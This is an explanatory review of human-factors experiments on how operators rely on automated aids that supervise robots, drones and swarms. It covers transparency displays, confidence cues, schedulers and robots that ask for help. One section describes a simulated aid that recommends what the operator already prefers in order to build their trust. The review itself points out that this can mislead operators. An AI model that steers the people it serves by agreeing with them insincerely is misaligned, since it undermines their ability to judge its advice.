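The US Department of Defense funded experiments in which participants saw what was uncertain about a plan but not the probability that it was right. In *Insights into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) describe a follow-up to Mercado and colleagues' two-plan experiment. The follow-up used the same task and the same agent error rate, but showed uncertainty separately from predicted outcomes.

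The simplest display gave the plan and the agent's reasons, for example that a drone called Hawk was the fastest aircraft. The second display added a projection, such as that Hawk would arrive first. The third added a statement about uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made because of it. In Bhaskara's example, the statement was "It is uncertain how long the search will take", and the agent assumed that the search would be short. An operator who had reason to expect a long search could therefore see that the plan might be based on a mistake.

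Participants accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones significantly more often with the third display than with the first. The third display added both projections and uncertainty, so finding out which of them helped requires comparing it with the second display instead. The third had the highest rates, but Bhaskara notes that a 2016 report on the same three displays lacked the statistics needed to tell whether each addition significantly improved the acceptance of right advice.

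The extra information took time to read. Participants responded significantly more slowly with the third display than with the first, although they did not report a higher workload. Stowers and colleagues (2020) likewise reported better decisions, slower responses and no significant increase in workload in a similar base-defense task.

Slower responses matter more when other robots are waiting. In the earlier fan-out example, an operator who examined the situation before approving needed 10 seconds per robot and could supervise seven. Two more seconds of reading per robot would reduce that to six robots.

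In Stowers and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted the agent's analysis of information most when the display included uncertainty. They trusted its suggested decisions most, and found the agent most usable, when the display included projections but no uncertainty. They rated the display with uncertainty the least usable of the three, although they made their best decisions with it. Adding uncertainty had increased usability in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, so the presentation may matter as much as the content. Stowers and colleagues used both text and graphics and did not test which made their display harder to use.

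*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants watched for threats while monitoring one small ground robot that carried supplies for soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when they saw its projections. Adding shaded areas around icons on the robot's display to show where its information was uncertain brought no further improvement, and trust fell slightly but not significantly.

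The different tasks may explain the different results. Mercado's and Stowers's participants chose between two plans, and an uncertain factor could change which one was better. The people watching the ground robot answered questions about its state and plans, so uncertainty about a hazard's exact position was of little use to them. Operators must also interpret information about uncertainty before it can help them.

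### Mistakes that confidence does not reveal

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong when they assigned the labels. Outside the laboratory, an aid must estimate its confidence from its own data, which may lack the fact that makes its advice wrong. In the earlier example of a boat chosen for its speed, the agent lacked the commander's latest message, so a confidence figure based on speed could be very high even though the advice was wrong. A statement about uncertainty has the same weakness, because it can list only the gaps the aid was designed to detect.

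Tatasciore and her co-authors warn that the influence of confidence labels becomes a problem in such cases. Suppose a failed data link makes half of the "highly confident" recommendations wrong, and an operator handles 50 of them before anyone notices. At the participants' average rates for that label, the operator would accept 9 of the 25 wrong recommendations, compared with 6 or 7 at their rates for the "somewhat confident" label. A supervisor who had learned to save time by accepting every "highly confident" recommendation without reading it would accept all 25.

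## When the aid withholds advice or shows details selectively

One way to prevent operators from accepting recommendations without checking them is to have the aid analyse the options but not recommend one. For example, it could estimate how much rain will delay each vehicle and leave the choice to the operator. Some researchers favour this because a recommendation takes over part of the decision and gives the operator less reason to study the analysis behind it. Operators who have to choose for themselves need the analysis, so they may read it more carefully and notice more of its mistakes, though they may also take longer.

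### The same analysis with and without a recommendation

Gegoff and colleagues tested this idea in a 2025 experiment in which 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. Each student completed 60 missions in which the aid outlined its recommended vehicle in yellow and 60 with no recommendation. One group saw no analysis. Another saw bar graphs of the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the aid had calculated those scores. The aid recommended the right vehicle in 82.5% of missions, and its analysis contained similar errors in missions without a recommendation.

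| | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen, all groups | 89% | 85% |
| Right vehicle chosen, groups with analysis | 91% | 86% |
| Time for a correct decision, all groups | 16.1 s | 17.4 s |
| Workload out of 100, groups with analysis | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Correct judgement of whether the analysis was accurate | 93% | 94% |
| Usability out of 100, groups with analysis | 61.5 | 58.5 |

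Someone who accepted every recommendation would have chosen the right vehicle 82.5% of the time. Participants did slightly better than that on their own and clearly better when they had both a recommendation and the analysis. Recommendations also helped participants reach correct decisions faster, but had no significant effect on workload or trust.

The analysis significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when it came with a recommendation, although the researchers had predicted that it would help most when people had to decide alone. This difference is uncertain, because the test of whether the benefit depended on the recommendation was not significant (p = .28).

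People can overrely on an aid's analysis even when it gives no recommendation. In the earlier thunderstorm example, the graph would still wrongly show Vehicle 2 as faster, and an operator who looked only at the bars would repeat the error.

After each mission, participants who saw the analysis had three seconds to say whether it was accurate. They answered correctly slightly more often when they had no recommendation, which Gegoff and colleagues took as a sign that they had examined the analysis more closely. The difference was statistically significant but was less than one extra correct answer in 60 missions. It might be larger in ordinary work, since the question gave even participants with a recommendation a reason to look for errors.

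Overall accuracy does not show whether people repeated fewer of the aid's mistakes when it recommended nothing. Suppose that, with a recommendation, people choose correctly in 95% of the missions where the aid is right and 72% of those where it is wrong. The aid is right in 82.5% of missions, so their overall accuracy is 0.825 × 95% + 0.175 × 72%, or 91%. Without a recommendation, the two percentages might be 87% and 81% respectively, or 86% overall. Both totals match the results for the groups with analysis. In this invented case, removing the recommendation reduces overreliance but makes people send the wrong vehicle more often overall. Removing it would be better only if the aid's mistakes tended to fall in the missions where a wrong choice does the most damage.

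How the aid presented its analysis affected speed more than whether it made a recommendation. Correct decisions took an average of 19.9 seconds when people saw only the final scores and 15.7 seconds when they also saw the steps. People who saw the steps reported a lower workload (52.9 compared with 59.3). The group without any analysis was the fastest, at 14.2 seconds, so even the graph with the steps took some time to read.

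### Letting operators ask for detail

Another option is to keep the recommendation and let operators choose when to see the reasons for it. Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to read details more thoroughly when they had asked for them, because asking suggests that they expect the details to be useful. If so, giving operators this choice might help them reject wrong advice. Always showing the fuller display had not, on average, led people to reject wrong advice more often.

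The researchers ran two experiments with the vehicle task and an aid that was right 80% of the time. Everyone completed 50 missions with a plain display, 50 with a detailed one that showed the aid's calculations, and 50 in which they could choose. In the first experiment, participants looked at the map for six seconds before each mission, without seeing the vehicles' scores or the aid's advice. They then rated the mission's difficulty and, if the mission offered a choice, picked a display. In the second experiment, they started with the plain display and could click to see the detail at any time during the mission.

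| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions in which they chose detail | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Participants who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

People chose the detailed display in fewer than half of the missions, even though it appeared without delay and added little clutter. The researchers had designed it that way after people in a pilot study were reluctant to ask for detail. People also differed widely in how often they asked. In the second experiment, almost a quarter never asked for detail and about one in seven always did.

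Participants mostly asked for detail when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average when they chose the detailed display, and 3.9 when they did not. In the second, 63% of those who had asked for detail at least once said they based the choice on difficulty, for example when several conditions affected the vehicles.

Letting people choose whether to see the detail worked no better than a fixed display in either experiment. In the first, people accepted 91% of correct recommendations when they could choose, 92% when they always had the detail and 88% when they never had it. The second experiment showed a similar pattern. The display had no significant effect on how often people rejected wrong recommendations in either experiment. In the first experiment, but not the second, people also rated their workload higher when they had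 to choose.

One likely reason is that the aid can be right about a hard mission and overlook a condition in one that looks simple. In 50 missions, an aid that is right 80% of the time makes 10 wrong recommendations. If an operator asks for detail in 43% of missions, and these requests are unrelated to the aid's mistakes, the detail will be on the screen for only about four of the 10. Operators would need to recognise when the aid was likely to fail, but a mission's difficulty may better predict their own mistakes than the aid's.

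People may also need practice before detail helps them. In the first 50 missions of the second experiment, participants using the detailed display were no better at telling right advice from wrong than those using the plain one, but in the last 50 missions, those using the detailed display were significantly better. An operator who rarely asks for detail gets less of this practice.

Tatasciore and her co-authors could not tell whether asking for detail improved people's decisions. People asked mainly on hard missions, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway, so simply comparing those missions with the others would be biased against the detailed display.

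In a 2020 experiment by Vered, Howe and colleagues, people managing uncrewed vehicles asked for detail 68% of the time. They decided faster and trusted the aid more than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and the two groups were about equally accurate. But stepping through every screen is slow, so the result does not show that asking for detail is faster than having all of it on one display.

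### A warning after repeated overreliance

A system could monitor operators' decisions and show a cue only when they seem to rely on automation too much or too little, instead of leaving the choice to them. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring information can increase people's workload. People may also stop paying attention to an indicator that is always visible.

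Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested such cues with one simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the road image themselves. The method compares two probabilities, the chance that an automatic inspection is right and the chance that a manual one is right. It works as follows:

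1. The system records whether the participant chose automatic or manual inspection.
2. It counts an automatic choice as overreliance if a manual inspection was more likely to be right. A manual choice counts as under-reliance if the automatic inspection was more likely to be right.
3. If the participant has overrelied at the current checkpoint and at one or both of the previous two, the system shows a cue.

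The experiment tested only overreliance. Of the 194 online participants, 78 flew the drone too far off the route and ran out of time, which left 116 for the analysis. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after the sixth checkpoint a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator showed everyone the current reliability throughout, and four of the five groups also received a cue when the system detected overreliance.

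| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Every group given a cue inspected significantly more by hand during the storm, but the group without one did not, even though its members could see the indicator fall, hear thunder and notice the poor visibility. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect, and only its group inspected significantly more by hand than the group without a cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" helped people see what they could do differently, whereas the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

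The groups did not differ significantly in correct inspections, but the group with the written message had a significantly higher d′ (0.92) than the group without a cue (0.38). This d′ measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, so it does not show how well people judged when to rely on the drone.

A rough calculation suggests how the message worked. Manual inspections during the storm were right about 86% of the time and automatic ones were set to be right 50% of the time. If a person does a share m of the inspections by hand, the expected share of correct inspections is

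0.50 + 0.36m.

This gives 58% for the group without a cue and 73% for the group with the message, close to the 60% and 72% in the table. The improvement is therefore about what would be expected if people simply did more inspections by hand. During the storm, inspecting by hand was the better choice at every checkpoint, so someone who had come to distrust the drone in general would have looked as well calibrated as someone who judged each inspection separately.

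The experiment also does not show that timing made the message effective, because the message questioned the participant's decision, while the indicator gave the drone's reliability. Showing the same message at random checkpoints, or at all of them, would separate the effect of its timing from that of its wording.

The rule considers only accuracy, but a busy supervisor may have good reason to accept a less accurate inspection. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the supervisor's chance of success by a weight, γ, that represents how willing the supervisor is to do the task by hand. If the supervisor is dealing with another robot and γ is 0.5, a manual success rate of 86% counts as 43%, which is below the drone's 50%, so the system would not show a cue.

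*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) describes two further experiments with a simulated drone. One alternated between conditions meant to produce overreliance and under-reliance, and in the other, people continuously steered a partly autonomous drone. Okamura reports that the method was effective in both.

### Predicting whether a cue will help

The drone system waited for repeated mistakes and did not estimate whether a cue would change the person's next decision. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) presents a method that makes this estimate before each decision. The experiment involved no robot. Crowdworkers saw 60 CAPTCHAs (images of distorted characters) and chose whether to type the characters themselves or leave the image to software. They chose before seeing the software's answer, so they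 were assigning a task, not judging a recommendation. The cue was the software's confidence in its reading.

For each image, the method goes through five steps:

1. It estimates the probability, p, that the software will read the image correctly.
2. A model predicts how likely the worker is to choose the software after seeing the confidence figure (r₁) and without seeing it (r₀). The predictions depend on the image and on the worker's earlier choices, the cues they saw and how their answers compared with the software's.
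3. The method calculates how far each prediction is from p.
4. It shows the cue if that would reduce the gap by more than a chosen threshold, t.
5. It adds the worker's choice to the record and moves on to the next image.

The fourth step amounts to showing the cue when

|r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p| > t.

(The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its explanation and examples fit this version.) A higher threshold produces fewer cues.

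In one case, the software had an 85.4% chance of reading the image correctly. The model predicted a 34.9% chance that the worker would choose the software without the cue and a 65.7% chance with it. Showing the cue would therefore reduce the gap between the software's chance of being correct and the worker's chance of choosing it from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7. The system showed the cue, and the worker chose the software, which read the image correctly.

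To train the model, Fukuchi and Yamada collected choices from 151 workers who saw cues on randomly selected images. Some workers saw no cues, and others saw them on every image. At its best, the model correctly predicted 81.6% of choices. The method then selected cues for another 52 workers.

The researchers assessed the workers' choices with an F-score, which combines how often the software correctly read the images workers gave it with how often workers gave it the images it could read. Workers who saw fewer cues had lower scores when the cues were random, but scores changed little with fewer cues when the method selected them. This interaction was significant (p = .007), which supports the claim that the method can leave out cues without making reliance worse.

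The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers did not assign workers to the two conditions at random, because the workers with random cues were the earlier group whose choices had trained the model. The F-score also does not directly count the images that workers correctly kept from the software. Since the software was right about half the time, a worker who gave it every image would score 0.67 out of 1 without using any judgement.

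The model could also mispredict a worker's choice. One worker gave the first three images to the software, which failed each time, and then stopped using it. On the fifth image, the model still predicted about a 96% chance that the worker would choose the software, with or without a cue, so the system showed none. The worker typed the characters by hand, although the software would have been right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model gave too much weight to the image's blue background. The software usually read blue images well, and many workers had noticed this, but this worker had recently seen it fail three times in a row.

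### Matching reliance to the chance of success

The method is designed to make the probability that a worker chooses the software equal to the probability that the software succeeds. This is a poor target for a single decision, even though it sounds like good calibration. For the same reason, a person whose aid is right 80% of the time does worse by accepting a random 80% of its advice than by accepting all of it.

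Suppose the software has a 70% chance of success, and a cue would raise the worker's chance of choosing it from 70% to 95%. The method would withhold the cue, because reliance already matches the chance of success. If a choice counts as right when the worker uses the software and it would succeed, or avoids it and it would fail, the chance of a right choice is

r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p).

The method withholds a cue that would have raised the worker's chance of choosing correctly from 58% to 68%.

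Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method also ignores how well the person can do the task. The workers correctly read 84.4% of the images they kept. A person that accurate should usually keep an image that the software has a 60% chance of reading correctly, yet the method would treat 60% as the ideal rate for giving it to the software. Okamura and Yamada's rule avoids this problem by comparing the person with the automation, but it does not predict whether a cue will change the person's mind. A system could combine the two methods by showing a cue when it is likely to move the operator towards the option with the better chance of success.

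### What the operator can do about a cue

A cue is more useful when the operator has a clear and reliable alternative. During the storm, participants could respond to the written message by inspecting the road themselves, which worked about 86% of the time. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, the unsuccessful feedback was an instruction to take their time and check the display carefully, which participants received when their trust in the aid was inappropriate. This was harder to act on, because checking helps only if the participant then finds the error.

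Supervising several robots would also make overreliance slower to detect. Okamura and Yamada's rule triggers a cue only after a second mistake. With one drone, that mistake can come at the next decision. A supervisor who attends to four robots in turn makes three other decisions before returning to the first, so if the system keeps a separate record for each robot, the earliest cue comes at the fifth decision. Combining the records would allow an earlier cue, but the cue might then appear because of mistakes with a different robot.

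A selective cue is also an alarm, and operators can learn to ignore it after false alarms. Suppose a supervisor overrelies on the aid in 10 of 100 decisions, and a system detects eight of these but wrongly flags 10% of the other 90. It will show 17 cues, nine of them false.

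## Schedulers that reassign robots or direct the operator's attention

Most of the aids described so far made one recommendation at a time, which the operator accepted or rejected. A scheduler instead assigns tasks to a whole team of robots and keeps revising the assignments during the mission. The operator can adjust the schedule, override it or request a new one at any time. An operator who does nothing in effect accepts the schedule, whether or not they have checked it.

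Experimenters can also rarely determine in advance which schedule is correct. Sending the nearest drone to a new target may leave another area unsearched, and how much that matters depends on what is in that area. Researchers therefore often cannot count how many times an operator was right to accept or reject the scheduler's advice. They have to infer overreliance and under-reliance from how well the operator and the robots perform together.

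### Inferring reliance from performance

Operators can improve on a scheduler because they may know something its designers left out. Schedulers are "brittle", the term Clare (2013) uses in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* for software that considers only the measurable factors its designers judged critical.

In a hypothetical mission, an operator has 20 chances to change the schedule. In five of them, the operator has information that the scheduler lacks, and each change gains 6 points. In the other 15, each change loses 2 points.

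| Operator's policy | Points gained | Points lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the schedule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change it every time | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Change it only with better information | 30 | 0 | +30 |

The first operator overrelies on the scheduler and the second under-relies on it, but their teams get the same score. Researchers can find out which error is more common by raising or lowering operators' trust and measuring how the score changes. If the score improves when trust falls, the operators were probably relying on the scheduler too much.

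Operators may also override a scheduler for reasons other than distrust. Clare lists high workload and a mismatch between the operator's goals and the scheduler's as further causes of poor performance. An operator who wants to save fuel might override a schedule even if they expect it to be the fastest.

The rate at which new plans arrive also matters, because the operator can agree or disagree with each one. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied how faster automated replanning affected the performance and workload of people supervising a network of different uncrewed vehicles. They saw implications for how organisations select and train operators.

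If an operator needs 10 seconds to compare a new plan with the current one, checking a new plan every minute takes a sixth of the operator's time, and checking one every 20 seconds takes half. An operator who ignores some plans may be saving time for other work. Accepting plans unread would also save time, so both under-reliance and overreliance become more tempting as plans arrive faster.

### Priming operators to trust a scheduler more or less

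In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) tried to change operators' trust through priming, which means influencing people's attitudes before a task. Three groups received different levels of trust priming, then supervised several kinds of simulated uncrewed vehicles with the help of an automated scheduler.

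The priming changed how much operators trusted the scheduler, both at the start and during the missions. Operators who often played computer and video games were more prone to overtrust it. Among these gamers, those primed to trust it less achieved 10% better system performance than those primed to trust it more.

This result suggests that the gamers primed towards higher trust were overrelying on the scheduler. But the 10% figure is a difference between two primed groups, so it could reflect a benefit from lowering trust, a harm from raising it, or both. It also doesn't show whether lowering trust would help people who rarely play games. Someone who already doubts the scheduler might then override it even more often and do worse.

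In the invented mission, extra changes made at random would gain nothing on average, because one gain of 6 points cancels three losses of 2. Lower trust would help only if the operator had better information for more than a quarter of the extra changes. The gamers' improvement therefore suggests their judgement was good enough to make extra scrutiny worthwhile.

Before testing priming on people, Clare used a simulation to predict its effect. The simulation linked the system's performance, the operator's perception of that performance, trust, interventions and workload, so that a change in one could affect the others. For example, an operator who loses trust may intervene more, become busier and then have less time to judge the next schedule. Clare checked the simulation against three earlier data sets, and its predictions for the new experiment were accurate. A designer could use a simulation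 like this to compare training methods before running an experiment.

Clare and his co-authors suggest priming operators during training and at regular intervals during missions. The priming would need to change as the scheduler changes, because a reminder to be sceptical could cause under-reliance if the software improved.

### Leaving a robot after 30 seconds

Software can also schedule the operator's attention. An operator who spends too long on one robot may neglect others, so *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) tested a cue for when to move on. Earlier research with single operators had found that such cues could improve detection and reduce workload.

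Forty-eight people worked in pairs, and each pair supervised 24 simulated robots searching for disaster victims. The robots explored by themselves and sent back video. When a person saw a victim, they could select the robot, steer it for a better view and mark the victim's position on a map. Half of the pairs divided the robots so that each person controlled 12, while the other half shared control of all 24.

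Every pair completed three 25-minute sessions:

- In one session, they received no cue.
- In another, a message and a beep advised a person to switch after 30 seconds on the same robot, and the person could ignore the advice.
- In the third, the same cue appeared, but after five more seconds the software switched the person to another robot chosen at random.

The cues had no significant effect on the number of victims that pairs found, missed or marked in the wrong place. With the cues, people steered robots more often but for shorter periods, especially when the software forced them to switch. They also took less time to mark a victim after selecting a robot, although forced switching may have lowered that average partly by cutting off the longest searches.

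Advice and forced switching differed mainly in how long victims were visible before someone marked them. Among pairs who divided the robots between them, the average was 88.0 seconds with advice, 103.2 seconds without a cue and 128.6 seconds with forced switching. Gao and colleagues suggest that forced switches interrupted people's work and made them spend time understanding a new situation.

The times varied widely between people. The significant test covered all three conditions together, so it does not establish that advice was faster than no cue. The cues had no significant effect for pairs who shared the robots, perhaps because one person could respond to a victim while the other was busy. However, the test of whether the cues' effect depended on how pairs organised the robots was not significant either.

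The 30-second limit may have been too short for this task. Gao and colleagues chose it partly because visual search research had found that the chance of finding a target declined after about 26 seconds. But in an earlier rescue experiment, people took about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot. The forced switch came at 35 seconds, when many people would have been about to finish. The software also chose the next robot at random, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a forced switch to a robot that urgently needed help.

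Gao and colleagues' simulation of the same task shows how the drawbacks and benefits could cancel out. They set the chance that a person would follow the advice at 70% and the chance that an interrupted search would produce nothing at 60%. For a search that would otherwise last more than 30 seconds, these settings imply a 42% chance of producing nothing with advice and a 60% chance with forced switching. Interrupting the search gives people more time for other robots. The simulation reproduced the pairs' overall results, but the 70% is a model setting, not a measured compliance rate.

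### Choosing the operator's next robot

A cue based only on time does not reflect what the robots are doing. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) used the robots' current states to decide which robot the operator should serve next. Their task, collecting objects in a maze, was the one Crandall and Cummings had used to study team size.

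In an earlier experiment with 16 people, operators with eight robots sent too many into the maze. In the last minute, they had to bring some back without an object and lost others. Crandall and colleagues used data from these missions to build a simulation that modeled four things: how a robot's state changes while the operator works with it, how it changes while the robot is alone, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, and which robot they choose.

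The researchers then replaced the operators' choices with other strategies. Each strategy ranked four kinds of robot that might need attention, such as those without a task and those that needed a new path. The ranking could change each minute of the eight-minute mission. Four kinds can be ranked in 24 ways, so there were 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible strategies. The researchers used a search algorithm to look for the best one.

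The strategy it found gave low priority to sending robots into the maze during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted that this strategy would raise the average score by nearly three points, with more than one extra object collected and fewer than half as many robots lost.

Twelve new people then tried three ways of choosing among eight robots. In manual mode, they chose for themselves. In guided mode, the display highlighted recommended robots in orange, but people could choose any robot. In automatic mode, the software chose a robot when they pressed a "Next" button, although they could exclude individual robots.

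| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the recommended strategy | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
| Extra time per interaction, compared with manual | None | About 0.6 s | About 1.6 s |

Scores did not differ significantly between the modes (p = 0.609), and the average was lowest in automatic mode. The simulation had assumed that the strategy would not change how long people spent on each robot, but people sometimes needed longer to understand a robot's situation when the software chose the robot. A more sensitive mouse wheel had also cut the time for one of their tasks from 20 seconds in the earlier experiment to 15. The simulation's predictions matched the results only after the researchers corrected for both changes.

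Treating all of the 60% agreement in guided mode as reliance would greatly overstate how much people relied on the recommendations. About 50% of their choices matched the strategy in manual mode, when they saw no recommendations, and random choices would have matched 30%. On balance, the highlighting therefore added only about 10 matches per 100 choices, or a fifth of the choices that would not otherwise have matched.

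Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models "should guide rather than dictate" operators' attention. Eight of the 12 people liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least. Many were frustrated when they could not choose a robot themselves. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they might have missed. Guidance also limits the damage when a model is wrong, and the mouse wheel example shows how easily that could happen.

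Guided mode did not improve performance significantly, so the case for it depends more on these preferences and on the model's weaknesses than on the scores. Participants, however, rated their workload lower in automatic mode. Three quarters of them did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, and one ignored them completely in guided mode because they were confusing. Letting operators refuse advice protects them from a bad model, but a good model may then have little effect.

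### Recommending what the operator already prefers

Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*, propose an aid designed to overcome this resistance by sometimes deliberately agreeing with the operator. It uses predicted reliance to decide what to recommend, whereas Fukuchi and Yamada's method used it only to decide whether to show a cue.

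The setting is a search-and-rescue mission in which an operator assigns tasks to drones or human searchers. For each assignment:

1. The operator provisionally chooses a task.
2. The aid predicts that choice from the operator's earlier ones, and separately predicts whether the operator will follow its advice.
3. If it predicts that the operator will follow, it recommends the task with the best expected result. Otherwise, it recommends the task it expects the operator to have chosen.
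4. The operator keeps the original choice or switches to the recommended task.

Agreeing costs little in the short term, because an operator who would reject the advice would keep the original choice anyway. The purpose is to make the operator more willing to follow the aid later. Heintzman and Williams describe this with a model in which the operator's belief in the aid, B, changes after each recommendation:

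new B = B + b₁(C − B) ± b₂(1 − B).

C is the aid's true capability. The b₁ term moves the belief towards C. The b₂ term raises the belief when the aid agrees with the operator and lowers it when the aid disagrees. The operator's preference for the aid gradually follows this belief, and the operator relies on the aid whenever the preference reaches a threshold.

Suppose B is 0.50, C is 0.80, and b₁ and b₂ are both 0.03. The belief rises to 0.524 if the aid agrees and falls to 0.494 if it disagrees, even though the aid is more capable than the operator thinks. An aid that often disagrees could therefore lose the operator's confidence even when its advice is good. But if the aid agreed every time, the belief would settle at 0.90, above the aid's true capability.

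Heintzman and Williams tested the aid only in simulation. They used a data set of about 694,000 choices between gambles, made by 926 people, and treated each gamble as a task for a robot. The software predicted about 80% of the choices correctly. These people had never seen the aid, so the researchers also had to simulate whether they would rely on it.

On average, the simulated operators relied on this aid between 3% and 28% more than on one that always recommended the best task. The gain was usually larger when operators were harder to persuade. The researchers built a preference for agreement into the simulated operators, so the results show that the method can exploit such a preference but not that real operators would respond this way.

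Heintzman and Williams also acknowledge that an aid might need to reduce reliance when an operator is using it unsafely, but leave this to future work.

Deliberate agreement could also mislead an operator who treats the aid as a second opinion. Suppose an operator choosing between two options is right 86% of the time, and an independent aid is right 90% of the time. When they agree, their choice is right about 98% of the time. If the aid only repeats the choice it predicts the operator will make, its agreement adds no evidence, and the choice is still right 86% of the time. An operator who could not tell the two kinds of agreement apart would be too confident in some decisions and might skip a useful check.

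### When a robot should ask for help

A robot can also direct its supervisor's attention by asking for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised one simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. For each object, the robot either tried to collect it alone or asked the supervisor to control its arm with a joystick. The supervisor could interrupt the robot's own attempts and take over.

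The team gained 3 points when the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 when it failed. A request for help earned 1 point, and an interruption earned nothing. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way.

Mangalindan and colleagues used data from 33 people to estimate how trust affected interruptions. Their model treats trust as either high or low and infers it from what the supervisor does. The model's trust estimates rose with people's own ratings of their trust. Supervisors nearly always let the robot try easy objects, but trust made a large difference to whether they let it try hard ones.

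| Hard objects | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the supervisor lets the robot try | 94% | 43% |
| Average score if the robot tries | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| Score if the robot asks for help | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average scores are calculated from the value of an uninterrupted attempt, which is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. The robot should therefore try a hard object when the supervisor's trust is high and ask for help when it is low. If the robot is unsure how much the supervisor trusts it, it should try the object when the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. The full calculation, which also considered later objects, gave the same threshold.

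Eighteen people worked with both the trust-based policy and one in which the robot never asked for help, collecting 20 easy and 20 hard objects each time. The median score was 84 points with the trust-based policy and 69 without it, a significant difference. People also reported more trust in the robot after working with the trust-based policy.

Luck may have widened the gap. If the robot's success rates were the same as in the first experiment, even a robot that tried every object without interruption would average only about 81 points. The comparison also did not include a simpler policy, asking for help with every hard object, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from estimating trust.

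The scoring also favours requests, because a request earns a point and an interruption does not, even though the supervisor does much the same work in both cases. One reason to prefer requests is that the supervisor does not have to spot the problem first. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with a hard object can repair trust. They estimated a 13% chance of moving from low to high trust after such a request, but the standard error was 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

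The policy adapts to the supervisor's reliance but is not designed to correct it. When a supervisor trusts the robot too much, the robot attempts more hard objects alone, although a quarter of those attempts fail. A robot designed to prevent overreliance might ask for help in those cases.

This problem is more serious when the supervisor has other work. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised the same kind of robot while keeping a cursor on a moving ball. The researchers used data from 11 people to estimate how trust and engagement in the tracking task affected the chance that a supervisor would let the robot try a hard object. At a trust level of 7, their formula gives a 67% chance when engagement is 5 out of 10 and a 91% chance when it is 9. People more engaged in tracking interrupted the robot less, as research on complacency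 would predict.

Under the new policy, the robot asked for help with hard objects when engagement was low, or when engagement was higher but trust was low. Five people tested it against a policy of never asking. The median score was 65.75 points with the new policy and 57 without it, and total interruptions fell from 23 to 16. These figures are preliminary because only five people took part. Neither experiment included several robots that might ask for help at the same time.

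Under the new policy, the robot attempts hard objects alone mainly when its supervisor is absorbed in tracking and least likely to step in. This can be the best choice under the experiment's scoring, which deducts 4 points for a failed attempt. If the penalty were more than 5 points, asking for help would score higher on every hard object, however much the supervisor trusted the robot.

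## Reliance on aids that steer robot swarms

A supervisor can check eight robots one at a time, but a swarm may contain hundreds. The robots in a swarm have no central controller. Each reacts to its neighbours according to simple rules, and the group's behaviour emerges from these reactions. Software can help an operator steer the group, or the swarm can act as the aid by combining what its robots sense into a recommendation. Either way, the operator has to judge the aid mainly from how the whole group behaves.

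### Telling a fault from normal movement

In a common model of flocking, each robot moves away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards those that are too far away, and otherwise matches the direction of the robots around it. A robot that suddenly turns away from the group may have a broken sensor or may be avoiding a collision. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023) points out that collective behaviour is not necessarily the sum of what the individual robots do. Explaining that one turn would therefore not explain what the swarm is doing.

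It is also hard to tell whether an operator who does nothing is being complacent. After a command, a swarm needs time to settle before the operator gives it another. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) call this wait "neglect benevolence" in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*. An operator who leaves a disordered swarm alone for a minute may be waiting sensibly or may have missed a fault.

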